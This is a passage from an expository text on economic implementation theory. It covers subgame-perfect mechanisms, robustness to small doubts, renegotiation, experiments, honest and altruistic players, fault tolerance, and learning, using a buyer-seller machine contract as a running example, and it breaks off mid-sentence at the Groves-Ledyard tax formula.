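Another way to avoid the monotonicity requirement is to let players move in turn, as in the multimatum, and use *subgame-perfect equilibria*, which rule out empty threats. Let *g*(*m*; *h*) be the outcome if the players follow the plans *m* from point *h* onwards. The plans *m* are a subgame-perfect equilibrium in state θ if, at every point *h*, no player *i* has another plan *m*ᵢ′ such that *i* prefers *g*(*m*ᵢ′, *m*₋ᵢ; *h*) to *g*(*m*; *h*) in θ, where *m*₋ᵢ are the others' plans. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that if players play such equilibria and the planner can move money between them, the planner can implement almost any rule.

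### A contract that tests the buyer

Alice is selling Bob a machine that costs her nothing to make. It is worth 14 to him if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both know the quality, but a court could not establish it. They want a contract under which Bob always gets the machine and pays exactly what it is worth to him. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studies this example, which it takes from Hart and Moore.

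The rule is not monotonic. Buying for 10 is right when the machine is worth 10. If it is worth 14 instead, that deal has not fallen in anyone's ranking, because Alice cares only about money and Bob now values the machine more. No mechanism can therefore implement the rule in Nash equilibrium, but this contract implements it in subgame-perfect equilibrium:

1. Bob reports the quality. If he says "high", he buys the machine for 14.
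2. If he says "low", Alice either accepts the report, and he pays 10, or challenges it.
3. If she challenges, Bob pays a fine of 9 to an outsider and may then buy the machine for 6. If he buys, the outsider passes the fine on to Alice. If he refuses, Alice also pays the outsider 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the machine.

The table shows what each of them gains, treating Alice's 50% chance of keeping the machine as worth half its value, as Aghion and colleagues do.

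| | Bob, worth 14 | Alice, worth 14 | Bob, worth 10 | Alice, worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob says "high" | 0 | 14 | −4 | 14 |
| Bob says "low", no challenge | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Challenge, Bob buys for 6 | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Challenge, Bob refuses | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

By the time Bob considers the offer of 6, he has already paid the fine. He prefers buying to the coin toss if the machine is worth more than 12 to him, so his choice reveals its quality. If it is worth 14, he would buy, and Alice would get 15 by challenging a false report and only 10 by accepting it. Bob expects her to challenge, so he tells the truth and gets 0 instead of −1. If the machine is worth 10, he would refuse, and a challenge would cost Alice 4, so she accepts his truthful report.

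When the machine is worth 14, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which Bob says "low" and plans to refuse any offer, and Alice doesn't challenge. Subgame perfection rules it out because Bob would do better to buy if she did challenge, but carrying out his threat to refuse would cost him only 1.

### Why money makes almost any rule implementable

Moore and Repullo's general mechanism tests each player in the same way. Player 1 reports tastes θ₁, and player 2 either agrees or challenges by naming other tastes φ₁. After a challenge, player 1 pays a large fine and chooses between two options, *x* and *y*, each a decision together with a payment. The planner picks them so that player 1 prefers *x* if the report is true and *y* if the challenge is:

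> *u*₁(*x*, θ₁) − *t*ₓ > *u*₁(*y*, θ₁) − *t*ᵧ, but *u*₁(*x*, φ₁) − *t*ₓ < *u*₁(*y*, φ₁) − *t*ᵧ.

If player 1 chooses *y*, player 2 receives the fine as a reward. If player 1 chooses *x*, player 2 pays a fine too. The players then switch roles. If nobody challenges, the planner applies the rule to the two reports.

As with undominated equilibrium, a change of preference between any two outcomes is enough, because the planner never carries out *x* or *y* in equilibrium and so can choose any pair over which the tastes differ. The fine only has to outweigh anything the players could gain from a different outcome, which is possible if their utilities are bounded. With more than two players, each player's tastes need to be known to only one other person.

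Moore and Repullo show why this matters with the example of a bridge. Suppose every household would pay 1 for it in one state, while in another the first household would pay 100. If the bridge is worth building in both states, a monotonic social choice function can't charge the first household more in the second, because no household ranks the original arrangement lower than before. A sequential mechanism can implement a rule that does charge it more.

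Moore and Repullo also prove a version in which any divisible good that everyone wants can serve as money. With three or more players, a planner can implement any social choice function under mild conditions. With two players, it is enough to have a sufficiently bad outcome as a punishment. When the rule selects an outcome in one state but drops it in another, the proof connects that outcome through a chain to a pair that some player ranks differently in the two states. At each link, a player could move the game to a later stage, and the last stage offers that pair. These general mechanisms use simultaneous moves and integer games, and Moore and Repullo present them to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

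### Near-complete information

In all these mechanisms, the players know the state for certain. To relax this slightly, suppose each player instead receives a private signal about the state. Under complete information, every signal is correct. Information is *near-complete* if the signals are wrong with only a small probability, governed by a number ε. Theorists ask what happens to the equilibria as ε approaches zero. When ε is small, everyone is almost certain of the state, almost certain that everyone else is almost certain, and so on. The players' preferences in each state don't change, and they have no preferences over the messages themselves.

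Chung and Ely (2002), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, examined how such doubts affect undominated Nash equilibrium. Their example has the same structure as the modified energy problem, where the wrong equilibrium in state 2 (Top and Left) disappears only because Bottom dominates Top for Alice.

Now suppose Alice's signal indicates state 2, but she thinks there is one chance in a million that it is wrong, in which case Bob knows that the state is 1. Bob might play Left in state 2 and Right in state 1. Against that strategy, Alice's choice matters only in state 1, where Top gives coal and Bottom gives nuclear power. She prefers coal there, so Top is no longer dominated. If Alice always plays Top and Bob always plays Left, neither gains by switching, and the authority gets oil in state 2 when it wanted nuclear power. These strategies remain an equilibrium however small Alice's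 doubt is, but not if she has none.

Chung and Ely prove that every mechanism has this problem if the social choice function is not monotonic. Suppose an undominated equilibrium gives the right outcome in θ, and that outcome does not fall in any player's ranking when the state changes to θ′. The same messages are then a Nash equilibrium in θ′, as in Maskin's proof, so only dominance can rule them out. But each equilibrium message is undominated in θ, so any message that dominates it in θ′ must do worse in θ against some behaviour of the other players. A player who thinks θ even slightly possible must allow for that behaviour, so the equilibrium message is no longer dominated.

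Chung and Ely therefore prove that only monotonic functions can be implemented in undominated equilibrium if no equilibrium may still produce a wrong outcome as players' doubts about the state shrink to zero. They assume that a player who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state, which is always true when rankings are strict.

With three or more players, a slightly stronger form of monotonicity and a version of no veto power are enough for implementation to survive slight doubt about the state, if the planner can always give each player something strictly worse than the right outcome. Chung and Ely's mechanism resembles Maskin's, but when the players agree on the true state, a lone dissenter is always strictly worse off. The truthful equilibrium is therefore strict, so a sufficiently small doubt can't make dissent worthwhile. The mechanism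 still needs an integer game.

### What the seller infers from a report

Aghion and colleagues show that slight doubts also affect the contract between Alice and Bob. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and that Alice's signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and Bob's only about 0.01 per cent. Suppose also that Bob always reports his signal truthfully. If Alice's signal is high but Bob says "low", one of the signals is wrong, and hers is wrong far more often than his. She is therefore about 99 per cent sure that the machine is worth 10, and doesn't challenge him. But then Bob can say "low" without being challenged even when his signal is high.

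So there is no equilibrium in which Bob always tells the truth. Aghion and colleagues prove that no sequence of mixed equilibria approaches the original behaviour, in which Bob reports truthfully and Alice challenges whenever her signal contradicts him.

This failure has little effect on the outcome. With these numbers, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which Bob says "low" about 3 per cent of the time when his signal is high, and Alice challenges about 80 per cent of the "low" reports that contradict her signal. A lie gains Bob 4 if she accepts it and costs him 1 if she challenges, so at that rate he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Alice gains 15 by challenging a lie, loses 4 by challenging the truth and gets 10 by accepting, so she is indifferent if about 74 per cent of these reports are lies. Because her own mistakes are rare, Bob needs to lie only rarely to reach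 that proportion. As her mistakes become rarer, so do his lies, and the outcome is almost always right. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their results about truth-telling leave room for such equilibria.

### What the buyer infers from a challenge

Their second result is that bad equilibria can appear with a different pattern of errors. Suppose that when a machine is worth 10, exactly one of the players gets a false high signal about 1 per cent of the time, while all other errors are about a hundred times rarer. If the signals differ, the low one is almost certainly right.

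In one equilibrium, Bob always says "low", Alice never challenges, and Bob would refuse to buy if she did. When his signal is high, he begins about 99.5 per cent sure that the machine is worth 14. Suppose Alice then challenges him. Because this has zero probability in the equilibrium, he can't use Bayes' rule to infer her signal and has to explain her move as a mistake. If he thinks she makes this mistake much more often when her signal is low, he concludes that the signals differ and that his own is almost certainly wrong. His probability that the machine is worth 14 falls to about 0.7 per cent, so he expects it to be worth only slightly more than 10 and refuses to buy it for 6.

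Alice foresees this, so she accepts the report and gets 10. Bob expects her to accept, so he says "low" even when he is almost sure that the machine is worth 14. His plan to refuse was an empty threat when he knew the value, but it is now a best response to his beliefs. The bad Nash equilibrium has therefore become a *sequential equilibrium*, in which each player's choices are optimal given their beliefs, and beliefs after an unexpected move are consistent with players making rare mistakes.

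Bob's inference is permissible but not especially natural. A refused challenge costs Alice 4 if the machine is poor and only 2 if it is good, so one might expect her to challenge by mistake more often when her signal is high. Aghion and colleagues reply that the equilibrium survives *forward induction*, a standard test that discards beliefs attributing a move to a player who could never have benefited from it. Alice could gain by challenging under either signal if she thought Bob would buy, so the test rules out neither.

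Their general theorem covers all finite sequential mechanisms with finitely many states. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, arbitrarily small doubts about the state can give it an additional sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome, and in at least one state that outcome stays wrong as the doubts vanish. The proof again starts from Maskin's. The equilibrium that gives the right outcome in one state is still a Nash equilibrium in another state where that outcome is wrong. Subgame perfection eliminates it there, but slight doubts allow beliefs that support it again. The theorem does not imply that the good equilibrium disappears or that players will reach the bad one.

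### Doubts about other people's tastes

In both of these bad equilibria, a player is unsure of their own preferences. Alice allows that she might prefer coal to nuclear power, and Bob comes to believe, after a challenge, that he values the machine less than he thought. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this.

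The restriction matters in the machine example. If Bob knows that the machine is worth 14 to him, no challenge can change his belief about its value, so he buys it for 6. Alice can rely on this, so the equilibrium in which he always says "low" disappears. She may still be unsure whether to believe him, so full truth-telling fails, but the equilibrium with rare lies remains. Similarly, Chung and Ely show that if players know their own preferences, any message that is dominated under complete information stays dominated whatever they believe about one another.

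The restriction seems natural when consumers trade familiar goods, but less so for contracts. Chung and Ely give the example of an employer whose future profit depends on how hard a worker has tried. The worker knows this best, so the employer may suspect that the worker knows better how much the employer will earn, and therefore how much risk the employer can take. A buyer might likewise suspect that the maker of a machine knows more about its quality.

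In *Continuous Implementation* and its supplement, Oury and Tercieux (2012) begin with a more modest aim. They require only one good equilibrium, but its outcomes must also stay close to the right ones when players' beliefs differ slightly from those in the planner's model. Two players count as similar if they have similar beliefs about the state, about each other's beliefs, and so on up to some high but finite level, beyond which their beliefs may differ completely. This allows for more kinds of doubt than near-complete information does.

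Oury and Tercieux find that this aim is closely connected to rationalizable implementation. Suppose a finite mechanism rationalizably implements a social choice function. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris show that players whose beliefs are close enough to those in the model have no additional rationalizable messages, so every rationalizable message still leads to the right outcome. Under complete information, rationalizable implementation requires strict Maskin monotonicity, so monotonicity also limits what a planner can achieve this way.

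### When the players can undo the punishment

A mechanism can also fail when the players have no doubt about the state, if they can renegotiate its outcome. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, illustrate this with two players and three outcomes. The right outcome is *a* in state θ and *b* in state φ. Player 2 prefers *a* to *b* in θ and *b* to *a* in φ, so the planner can let player 2 choose between them. But in θ player 2 prefers *c* to *a*, and both players prefer *c* to *b*. If they always replace *b* with *c* in θ, player 2 will choose *b* to get *c*.

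The same problem can arise in Alice and Bob's contract. Suppose the machine is worth 14, Bob has falsely said "low", and Alice has challenged him. If he refuses to buy, together they lose 18 in fines. Suppose they can cancel the fines before the outsider collects them, and that they share the saving equally. Each is then 9 better off, so Bob ends up with 7 instead of −2. If he bought at 6, his fine would go to Alice and he would end up with −1, so he now refuses. Alice also gets 7, which is less than the 10 she gets by accepting his lie. She therefore doesn't challenge, and Bob pays 10 whatever the machine is worth.

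Maskin and Moore treat renegotiation as a function *h*(*a*, θ), which gives the outcome the players end up with if the mechanism prescribes *a* in state θ. They assume that the players can predict this outcome, that it is Pareto optimal, and that nobody is worse off than under *a*. To determine which rules are implementable, a planner can apply a version of monotonicity to the renegotiated outcomes instead of the original ones. Renegotiation can make players' preferences the same in two states where they used to differ, but Maskin and Moore conclude that the loss of effective punishments is typically the bigger problem.

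They suggest lotteries as punishments that are harder to undo. Each result can be Pareto optimal, so the players have nothing to renegotiate after the draw, but those who dislike risk still want to avoid the lottery. This works only if the players cannot renegotiate before the draw. Moore and Repullo point out that a third player can also help, because the fines can go to that player instead of leaving the group. Cancelling the fines would then make the third player worse off. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the general results for economies seem to hold despite renegotiation when there are three or more players.

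Maskin and Moore disagree about whether the parties to a contract can commit not to renegotiate it. Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that fully rational parties should be able to, and Moore and Oliver Hart have argued against this. The joint paper by Maskin and Moore assumes that commitment is impossible.

Renegotiation also undermines virtual implementation, which could otherwise make Alice and Bob's rule monotonic. Suppose Bob pays 10 for a low-quality machine but receives it with only 99 per cent probability. If the machine is worth 10 to him, he prefers this to paying 10.11 for certain delivery, because he loses 0.10 instead of 0.11. If it is worth 14, he prefers certain delivery, which gives him 3.89 instead of 3.86. The planner can use this difference to tell the two cases apart. But in the 1 per cent of cases where Bob is supposed to go without the machine, he and Alice both still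 want to trade it and can agree to do so.

Ownership can sometimes provide an incentive to invest when such a contract cannot. In another example from Aghion and colleagues, Alice, the seller, can invest to make high quality more likely, but only Bob, the buyer, learns the machine's value. Suppose Alice owns the machine and it is worth 10 in some other use. She can offer it to Bob for just under 14 and put it to the other use if he refuses. She then gains almost 4 whenever the quality is high, so she has the right incentive to invest. If an unsold machine were worthless, they would have to trade it at either quality to avoid waste. Bob could then always claim that the quality was low, so Alice would have no reason to invest.

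### How people play the challenge game

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment, modelled on the machine contract, that Aghion, Fehr, Holden and Wilkening ran in 2009. Subjects played the game ten times as buyer or seller. In one version, both knew the value. In the other, each drew a coloured ball from an urn as a private signal of the value, which was right 90 per cent of the time.

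When both players knew the value, the share of buyers who said "low" despite a high signal fell from about 40 per cent to 10 per cent over the ten rounds. With private signals, it stayed above 40 per cent. Over rounds 6 to 10, the share averaged 24 per cent when both players knew the value and 42 per cent with private signals. Uncertainty therefore seems to have made it harder for players to learn to tell the truth. But a signal that is wrong one time in ten leaves much more doubt than the theorems assume, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if players were almost certain.

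The published study, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017), also found that buyers lied in a substantial number of cases even when both players knew the value. The payoffs in the machine example suggest one reason. When the machine is worth 14, Bob expects to gain by lying unless he thinks Alice will challenge at least 80 per cent of the time. Even a buyer who understands the game perfectly should therefore lie if he has moderate doubts about whether the seller will challenge.

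The seller also has reason to doubt the buyer. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening found in 2021 that the large fines in these mechanisms provoke buyers to retaliate against sellers who rightly challenge them. In the machine example, if Bob is caught lying, he can refuse the offer at a cost to himself of only 1, which reduces Alice's payoff from 15 to −2. She should therefore accept a lie if she expects him to refuse more than about 29 per cent of the time.

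Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, designed a two-stage mechanism in which players report simultaneously. Alice cannot abandon her own signal in favour of Bob's report because she has not heard it when she makes hers. The mechanism can implement any social choice function under complete information, as long as players start out with common belief in one another's rationality, even if they may believe anything about one another after an unexpected move.

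Chen and colleagues also prove that the mechanism is robust to small doubts about the state. But when the function is non-monotonic, no finite mechanism can be robust to every kind of small doubt, because by the theorem of Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, some kinds create a bad equilibrium. In the laboratory, the simultaneous mechanism performed well both with and without uncertainty about the value. Chen and colleagues report that it produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and that subjects were willing to use it when they had the choice.

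## Players who value honesty or other people, and players who err

Implementation theory usually assumes that players care only about the outcome. But many equilibria hold only because some players are indifferent, so even a motive too weak to outweigh any difference in outcomes can determine which equilibria survive. In the agreement mechanism, where the planner ignores a lone dissenter, every unanimous report is an equilibrium, true or false. If one player slightly dislikes lying, the unanimous lies stop being equilibria, but if that player slightly enjoys lying, the truth is the only unanimous report that stops being an equilibrium.

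When players dislike lying, a planner can implement a much wider set of rules. One kind of altruism narrows the set, and so does allowing for unpredictable mistakes.

### Telling the truth when a lie gains nothing

*Role of honesty in full implementation* (Matsushima, 2008) shows that even a weak dislike of pointless lies can remove unwanted equilibria. *Behavioral aspects of implementation theory* (Matsushima, 2008) uses one mechanism for every problem to implement any outcome that the players regard as socially desirable. Both articles assume that all the players dislike lying.

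Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, showed that one *partially honest* player is enough. Given the others' messages, such a player strictly prefers reporting the true state to reporting a false one if the truth leads to an outcome at least as good, but lies if a lie would lead to a better one.

With three or more players, at least one of them partially honest, a planner can implement every rule that satisfies no veto power. Each player announces an outcome, a state and a positive integer:

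1. If at least *n* − 1 players announce the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is right in that state, the planner carries it out.
2. Otherwise, the player with the highest integer gets the outcome he or she announced.

Let θ\* be the true state. If all players announce θ\* and the same outcome, one that the social choice rule selects in θ\*, this is an equilibrium, because no player can change the outcome alone and everyone is already telling the truth.

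Now suppose all players announce a false state θ and an outcome *b* that is right in θ. In Maskin's proof, a harmful consensus like this breaks down because monotonicity guarantees that someone can get a better outcome by dissenting. Here, the partially honest player switches to the true state θ\*. The other *n* − 1 players still agree, so the outcome is still *b*, and the player is better off for having told the truth. So no unanimous lie is an equilibrium, even without monotonicity. As in Maskin's proof, the no-veto-power condition ensures that any other equilibrium gives a right outcome.

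Plurality rule, which is not monotonic, shows the difference. When three voters have the rankings *abc*, *cab* and *cba*, candidate *c* should win alone. In the canonical mechanism, it is an equilibrium for all three to announce *a* and claim that the third voter's ranking is *bca*, which would make *a* one of three tied winners. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*, but they would also prefer it to *a* if the announced rankings were true, so the planner refuses to switch to *c*. In Dutta and Sen's mechanism, an honest voter corrects the report even though the outcome stays the same. Voter 2 or voter 3 can then start the integer game and get *c*.

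The honest voter may be voter 1, whose favourite is *a* and who loses most when the consensus breaks. Nash equilibrium holds the other messages fixed, so it assumes the voter loses nothing by making the correction. A voter who looked one step ahead would foresee the loss and might prefer to keep quiet.

### What the planner must know about honesty

So far the planner has had to know that somebody is partially honest, though not who. Dutta and Sen show that it is enough for somebody to be partially honest with positive probability. Suppose that Carol is partially honest with a small probability ε and otherwise selfish, and that everyone else is selfish. If the others and a selfish Carol agree on a lie, an honest Carol tells the truth instead. Alice can then announce her favourite outcome and a very high integer. If Carol is selfish, Alice is the only dissenter and nothing changes. If Carol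 is honest, there are two dissenters and Alice wins the integer game. Alice therefore gains by dissenting unless she already has her favourite outcome. The same holds for everyone except Carol, so the lie can be an equilibrium only if they all have their favourite outcome already, and by no veto power that outcome is right. The proof works for any positive ε, but it relies on Alice acting on a chance of ε, even if that is one in a billion.

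The honest player must also care about the accuracy of the whole report, including what it says about others. If voter 1 were the only honest voter and minded only lies about his or her own ranking, the false consensus in the plurality example would remain an equilibrium, because it is wrong only about voter 3. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) examine whether Dutta and Sen's theorem holds under weaker standards of honesty, which require a report to be accurate about only some members of the group.

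There must also be no opposing motive of similar strength. In the challenge-game experiments, the buyers who retaliated against sellers also had a motive besides money, and it worked against the mechanism.

### An economy of honest people, and a pair of them

If all players are partially honest, a mechanism for an exchange economy with at least three people needs no integer game. Everyone reports the state. If all agree, the planner applies the social choice function. If exactly one person dissents, the dissenter gets the bundle the function prescribes for the state the others report, and the others get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything.

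What a player receives never depends on that player's own report, so the only reason to prefer one report to another is a preference for honesty. Telling the truth is therefore strictly best whatever the others do, which also rules out mixed equilibria. Dutta and Sen can implement any social choice function this way, but a single careless player leaves everyone else with nothing. If the players did not value honesty, three of them could report three different states and all get nothing in equilibrium.

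With two players, honesty makes monotonicity unnecessary, but the planner still needs an outcome that deters both players from causing a mismatch. Suppose Alice ranks oil first and gas last, Bob ranks gas first and oil last, and the rule selects both. The planner needs an outcome that Alice ranks no higher than gas and Bob ranks no higher than oil, but no such outcome exists. So if all strict rankings are possible, the planner cannot implement the weak Pareto rule even when both players are honest.

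Two-player rules no longer have to be dictatorial, however. In one such rule, Alice and Bob have vetoes that add up to one fewer than the number of options. Each vetoes their lowest-ranked options, and the rule selects every Pareto-optimal option that remains. Each player therefore ranks a selected option above at least as many others as they have vetoes. The sizes of Alice's lower contour set at one selected option and Bob's at another then add up to more than the number of options, so the two sets must overlap. Dutta and Sen prove that this rule is implementable with just one honest player, and without the lotteries that Laslier and colleagues use.

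### Evidence and the cost of lying

*Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2012) treats honesty as one case of a more general theory. Each player sends a message and chooses a piece of evidence, such as a diploma, to submit. Producing evidence can lower a player's utility, by an amount that depends on the state, and the planner cannot force anyone to produce a particular piece. In equilibrium, the outcome must be one that the social choice rule selects, and no player may lose more utility than necessary from producing evidence.

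Monotonicity then applies to outcomes and evidence together. Let *e*ᵢ(θ) be the evidence that player *i* provides in equilibrium in state θ. A social choice function *f* is *evidence-monotonic* if the planner can choose this costless evidence so that the following holds:

> If *f*(θ) ≠ *f*(θ′), then there are a player *i*, an outcome *a* and evidence *e* such that in θ, *i* likes *f*(θ) with *e*ᵢ(θ) at least as much as *a* with *e*, but in θ′, *i* strictly prefers *a* with *e*.

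Every implementable function is evidence-monotonic. Evidence-monotonicity is also sufficient for implementation if there are at least three players and, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one.

Suppose the evidence is a statement of the state, and a player is slightly worse off making a false statement. When the state changes from θ to θ′, the old statement becomes false, and the player would prefer the same outcome with a true statement. This is the reversal the condition requires, and it exists for every pair of states, so every social choice function is evidence-monotonic. That includes utilitarian functions, which no refinement of Nash equilibrium can implement if players are selfish. Honest players report how strongly people feel, but they can do so only if they know one another's utilities on a common scale.

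Other kinds of evidence can be useless. Suppose a planner wants to give a job to the ablest worker and pay that worker exactly their output. Education teaches nothing, but abler workers find it easier to acquire. Going without education takes no effort in any state, so there may be an equilibrium in which nobody acquires it. If the ablest worker's output is 9 instead of 10, the wage should be 9. But education is now harder for that worker and no easier for the others, so anyone who was content to go without it when the output was 10 still is. A mechanism that pays 10 when the output is 10 therefore also has an equilibrium that pays 10 when the output is 9.

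Having no education is the least costly evidence in every state, whereas a statement is the least costly only in the one state where it is true. Part of the difficulty also comes from defining success to exclude equilibria in which players bear costs. Kartik and Tercieux acknowledge that a planner willing to accept such costs can generally implement more.

### Players who serve one another

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, study players who act for one another's benefit. They use *Berge equilibrium*, proposed by Claude Berge in 1957, in which no player would get a better outcome if the others changed their messages together while that player's message stayed fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two selfish players both defect although both would gain from cooperating, the Berge equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

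One might expect such players to make the planner's task easier. Consider Maskin's *king-maker* rule, under which Alice appoints either Bob or Carol, who then chooses the outcome. The rule selects Bob's and Carol's favourites, and with three or more players it is implementable in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the rankings are:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | gas | oil |
| Second | coal | oil | coal |
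| Worst | oil | coal | gas |

A mechanism that implements the rule in Berge equilibrium would need one equilibrium that leads to gas and another that leads to oil. When Alice sends her message from the oil equilibrium, the others cannot get her anything better than oil. She ranks oil last, so the outcome must be oil whatever the others send. By the same reasoning, Carol ranks gas last, so her message from the gas equilibrium must always lead to gas. If Alice and Carol sent these messages together, the outcome would have to be both oil and gas, so no such mechanism exists. The weak Pareto rule, which is also implementable in Nash equilibrium with three or more players, fails for a similar reason.

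Savva and colleagues' main theorem is that if all strict rankings are possible, any weakly Pareto efficient rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however many players there are. To prove this, suppose nobody is a dictator. Then for each player *i* there is a state θᵢ in which the rule selects some outcome *x*ᵢ that is not *i*'s favourite.

1. Let each player send his or her message from the equilibrium that leads to *x*ᵢ in θᵢ, and call the resulting outcome *w*. As in the example, each player ranks *w* no higher than *x*ᵢ in θᵢ.
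2. Construct a state in which each player ranks first everything he or she preferred to *x*ᵢ, then *w*, then the rest. The same messages are a Berge equilibrium there, so the rule must select *w*. If some outcome had been better than *x*ᵢ for every player, everyone would now prefer it to *w*, and the rule would not be efficient. So no single outcome can be better than *x*ᵢ for every player.
3. For each player, pick an outcome that he or she preferred to *x*ᵢ. By step 2, these cannot all be the same. Suppose there are three players and the outcomes are *a*, *b* and *c*. Take a state in which the players rank these three above everything else, in the orders *cba*, *acb* and *bac*. An efficient rule must select one of them, say *a*. Players 1 and 3 prefer *b* to *a*, and player 2 preferred *b* to *x*₂. So *b* is better for all three than an outcome the rule selects, which contradicts step 2.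 The same argument works if the rule selects *b* or *c*.

Every rule that a planner can implement in Berge equilibrium can also be implemented in Nash equilibrium. With two players, the reverse is also true, because the planner can swap who chooses which message. If Bob chooses his message to please Alice and she chooses hers to please him, the outcome is the same when each selfishly chooses the other's message.

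Berge equilibrium allows everyone but one player to change messages at once, so in larger groups the planner cannot identify a lone dissenter. This problem, which Nash implementation has only with two players, therefore arises in groups of every size. As in the two-player case, an outcome that everyone dislikes can help. For example, if people are to be matched in pairs and everyone would rather have any partner than be single, a planner can implement the set of stable matchings.

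The theorem is about a norm of play and does not apply to altruistic tastes. If Alice is glad when Bob is warm, that is part of her ranking of the outcomes, and Maskin's theorem applies as usual. Berge equilibrium ignores what players can do for themselves, which is an extreme assumption. Savva and colleagues mention more hopeful results for different kinds of concern for others. Bierbrauer and Netzer found in 2016 that a planner can achieve Pareto-efficient outcomes if everyone knows how much weight the players give to kindness, though this guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is good.

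### Mistakes that nobody can predict

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz 2002) assumes that up to *k* of the *n* players may be *faulty* and do anything, whether by mistake, out of malice or because they want something the mechanism does not offer. The planner and the other players know *k* but not who is faulty. Eliaz took the idea from computer science, where engineers design networks that keep working when some processors fail. A mechanism must also give the non-faulty players incentives to do their part, which working processors do not need.

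In a *k-fault-tolerant equilibrium*, each player's message is a best reply as long as at most *k* others deviate, whoever they are and whatever they send. With *k* = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and with *k* = *n* − 1 every player's message is a dominant strategy. The outcome must also remain right after any *k* players change their messages. Dutta and Sen's first mechanism does not fully meet these requirements. One false report does not change the outcome of a truthful consensus, but a player who expects such a report can start the integer game.

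Eliaz's theorem requires at least three players and *k* < *n*/2 − 1, so that all the faulty players plus one sound player are still not a majority. Tolerating one faulty player therefore needs at least five players, and tolerating two needs at least seven.

The rule must also satisfy more than monotonicity. Suppose a social choice function selects *a* in θ but not in θ′. An equilibrium that leads to *a* in θ must then no longer be an equilibrium in θ′. Changing *k* messages does not alter the outcome, so *k* + 1 players must change their messages to reach some other outcome *b* that one of them prefers to *a* in θ′. But any one of these players might be the only one of them who is not faulty, so none of them can prefer *b* to *a* in θ, whereas ordinary monotonicity requires this of only one player.

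Suppose five voters adopt a reform only if all of them prefer it to the status quo. This rule is monotonic, but it cannot tolerate even one faulty player. If Alice is the only opponent, the rule selects the status quo, and if she changes her mind, it selects the reform. The condition for tolerating one faulty player requires two voters who do not prefer the reform in the first state. Alice is the only one, so the planner in effect cannot tell her objection from a fault.

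Eliaz's condition for social choice functions, *k-monotonicity*, is necessary and, together with no veto power, sufficient within the bound on *k*. The constrained Walrasian rule satisfies it even for *k* = *n* − 1. This is plausible because the planner can offer one consumer a test bundle and give the others nothing, which none of those others would prefer.

### Random errors, and choices that no ranking explains

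Mistakes may also follow a pattern. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better messages more often but not always, and correctly expect one another's errors. In the *logit* version, the probability of a message is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is its expected utility and λ measures the player's accuracy. If one of two messages gives one more unit of expected utility, a player chooses it 73 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and over 99 per cent when λ is 5.

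But a player sends two equally good messages equally often, no matter how large λ is. In the majority-vote example, voter 3 alone cannot change a truthful consensus on *x*, so voter 3 would send the consensus message no more often than any other.

*To err is human* (Tumennasan 2013) studies what a planner can implement as λ grows without limit and errors become rare. The rule must satisfy *quasimonotonicity*, a small variation on Maskin's condition, and *no worst alternative*, which keeps it from selecting an outcome that some player likes least. If the rule selected such an outcome, the planner could not make that player strictly worse off for sending the wrong message. With three or more players, these conditions are also sufficient. Random errors that become rare therefore change the requirements much less than the unpredictable errors Eliaz studies.

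Geoffroy de Clippel's *Behavioral Implementation* (2014) describes each player by a choice function instead of preferences. The function gives the outcome the player would pick from any set of outcomes. In equilibrium, each player would pick the current outcome from the set he or she can attain by changing only his or her own message. Maskin's argument still applies. If every player would pick the same outcome from the same attainable set in another state, they are still in equilibrium, so the rule must select that outcome in that state too. When choices follow a ranking, this condition reduces to monotonicity.

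When a player's choices don't follow a ranking, an option she doesn't pick can affect which one she does. Suppose Alice picks gas when she can have gas or oil, but picks oil when coal is also available. A planner who wants an equilibrium with oil and has to leave gas available to her must leave coal available too. This dependence can help the planner, because two states in which Alice makes the same choice from every pair may still differ in what she picks from all three. It can also hurt, because removing an awkward outcome from a player's attainable set may now break the intended equilibrium.

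## Whether players can learn their way to the equilibrium

Players who don't know one another's preferences can't work out a Nash equilibrium in advance. But if they play the same game many times, each can adjust to what the others did before, and they may still reach an equilibrium. A mechanism could then work without complete information. Having only one equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players will reach it, because if they all correct the same error at once, they may overshoot and end up further away.

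Economists have studied the problem most closely for *public goods*, such as street lighting, which everyone enjoys in the same amount. When contributions are voluntary, people have reason to let others pay. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard in 1977, and Mark Walker in 1981, designed taxes that solve this free-rider problem in equilibrium. Each player names one number, the planner provides the sum of the numbers, and the taxes exactly cover the cost. Both mechanisms have efficient equilibria, but players who adjust step by step can reach them in only one of the two.

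### The two tax formulas

Let *m*ᵢ be the amount that player *i* asks to add to the total, which may be negative. With *n* players and a cost of κ per unit, the planner provides *y* = *m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ. As Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, sets out the Groves-Ledyard mechanism, player *i* pays

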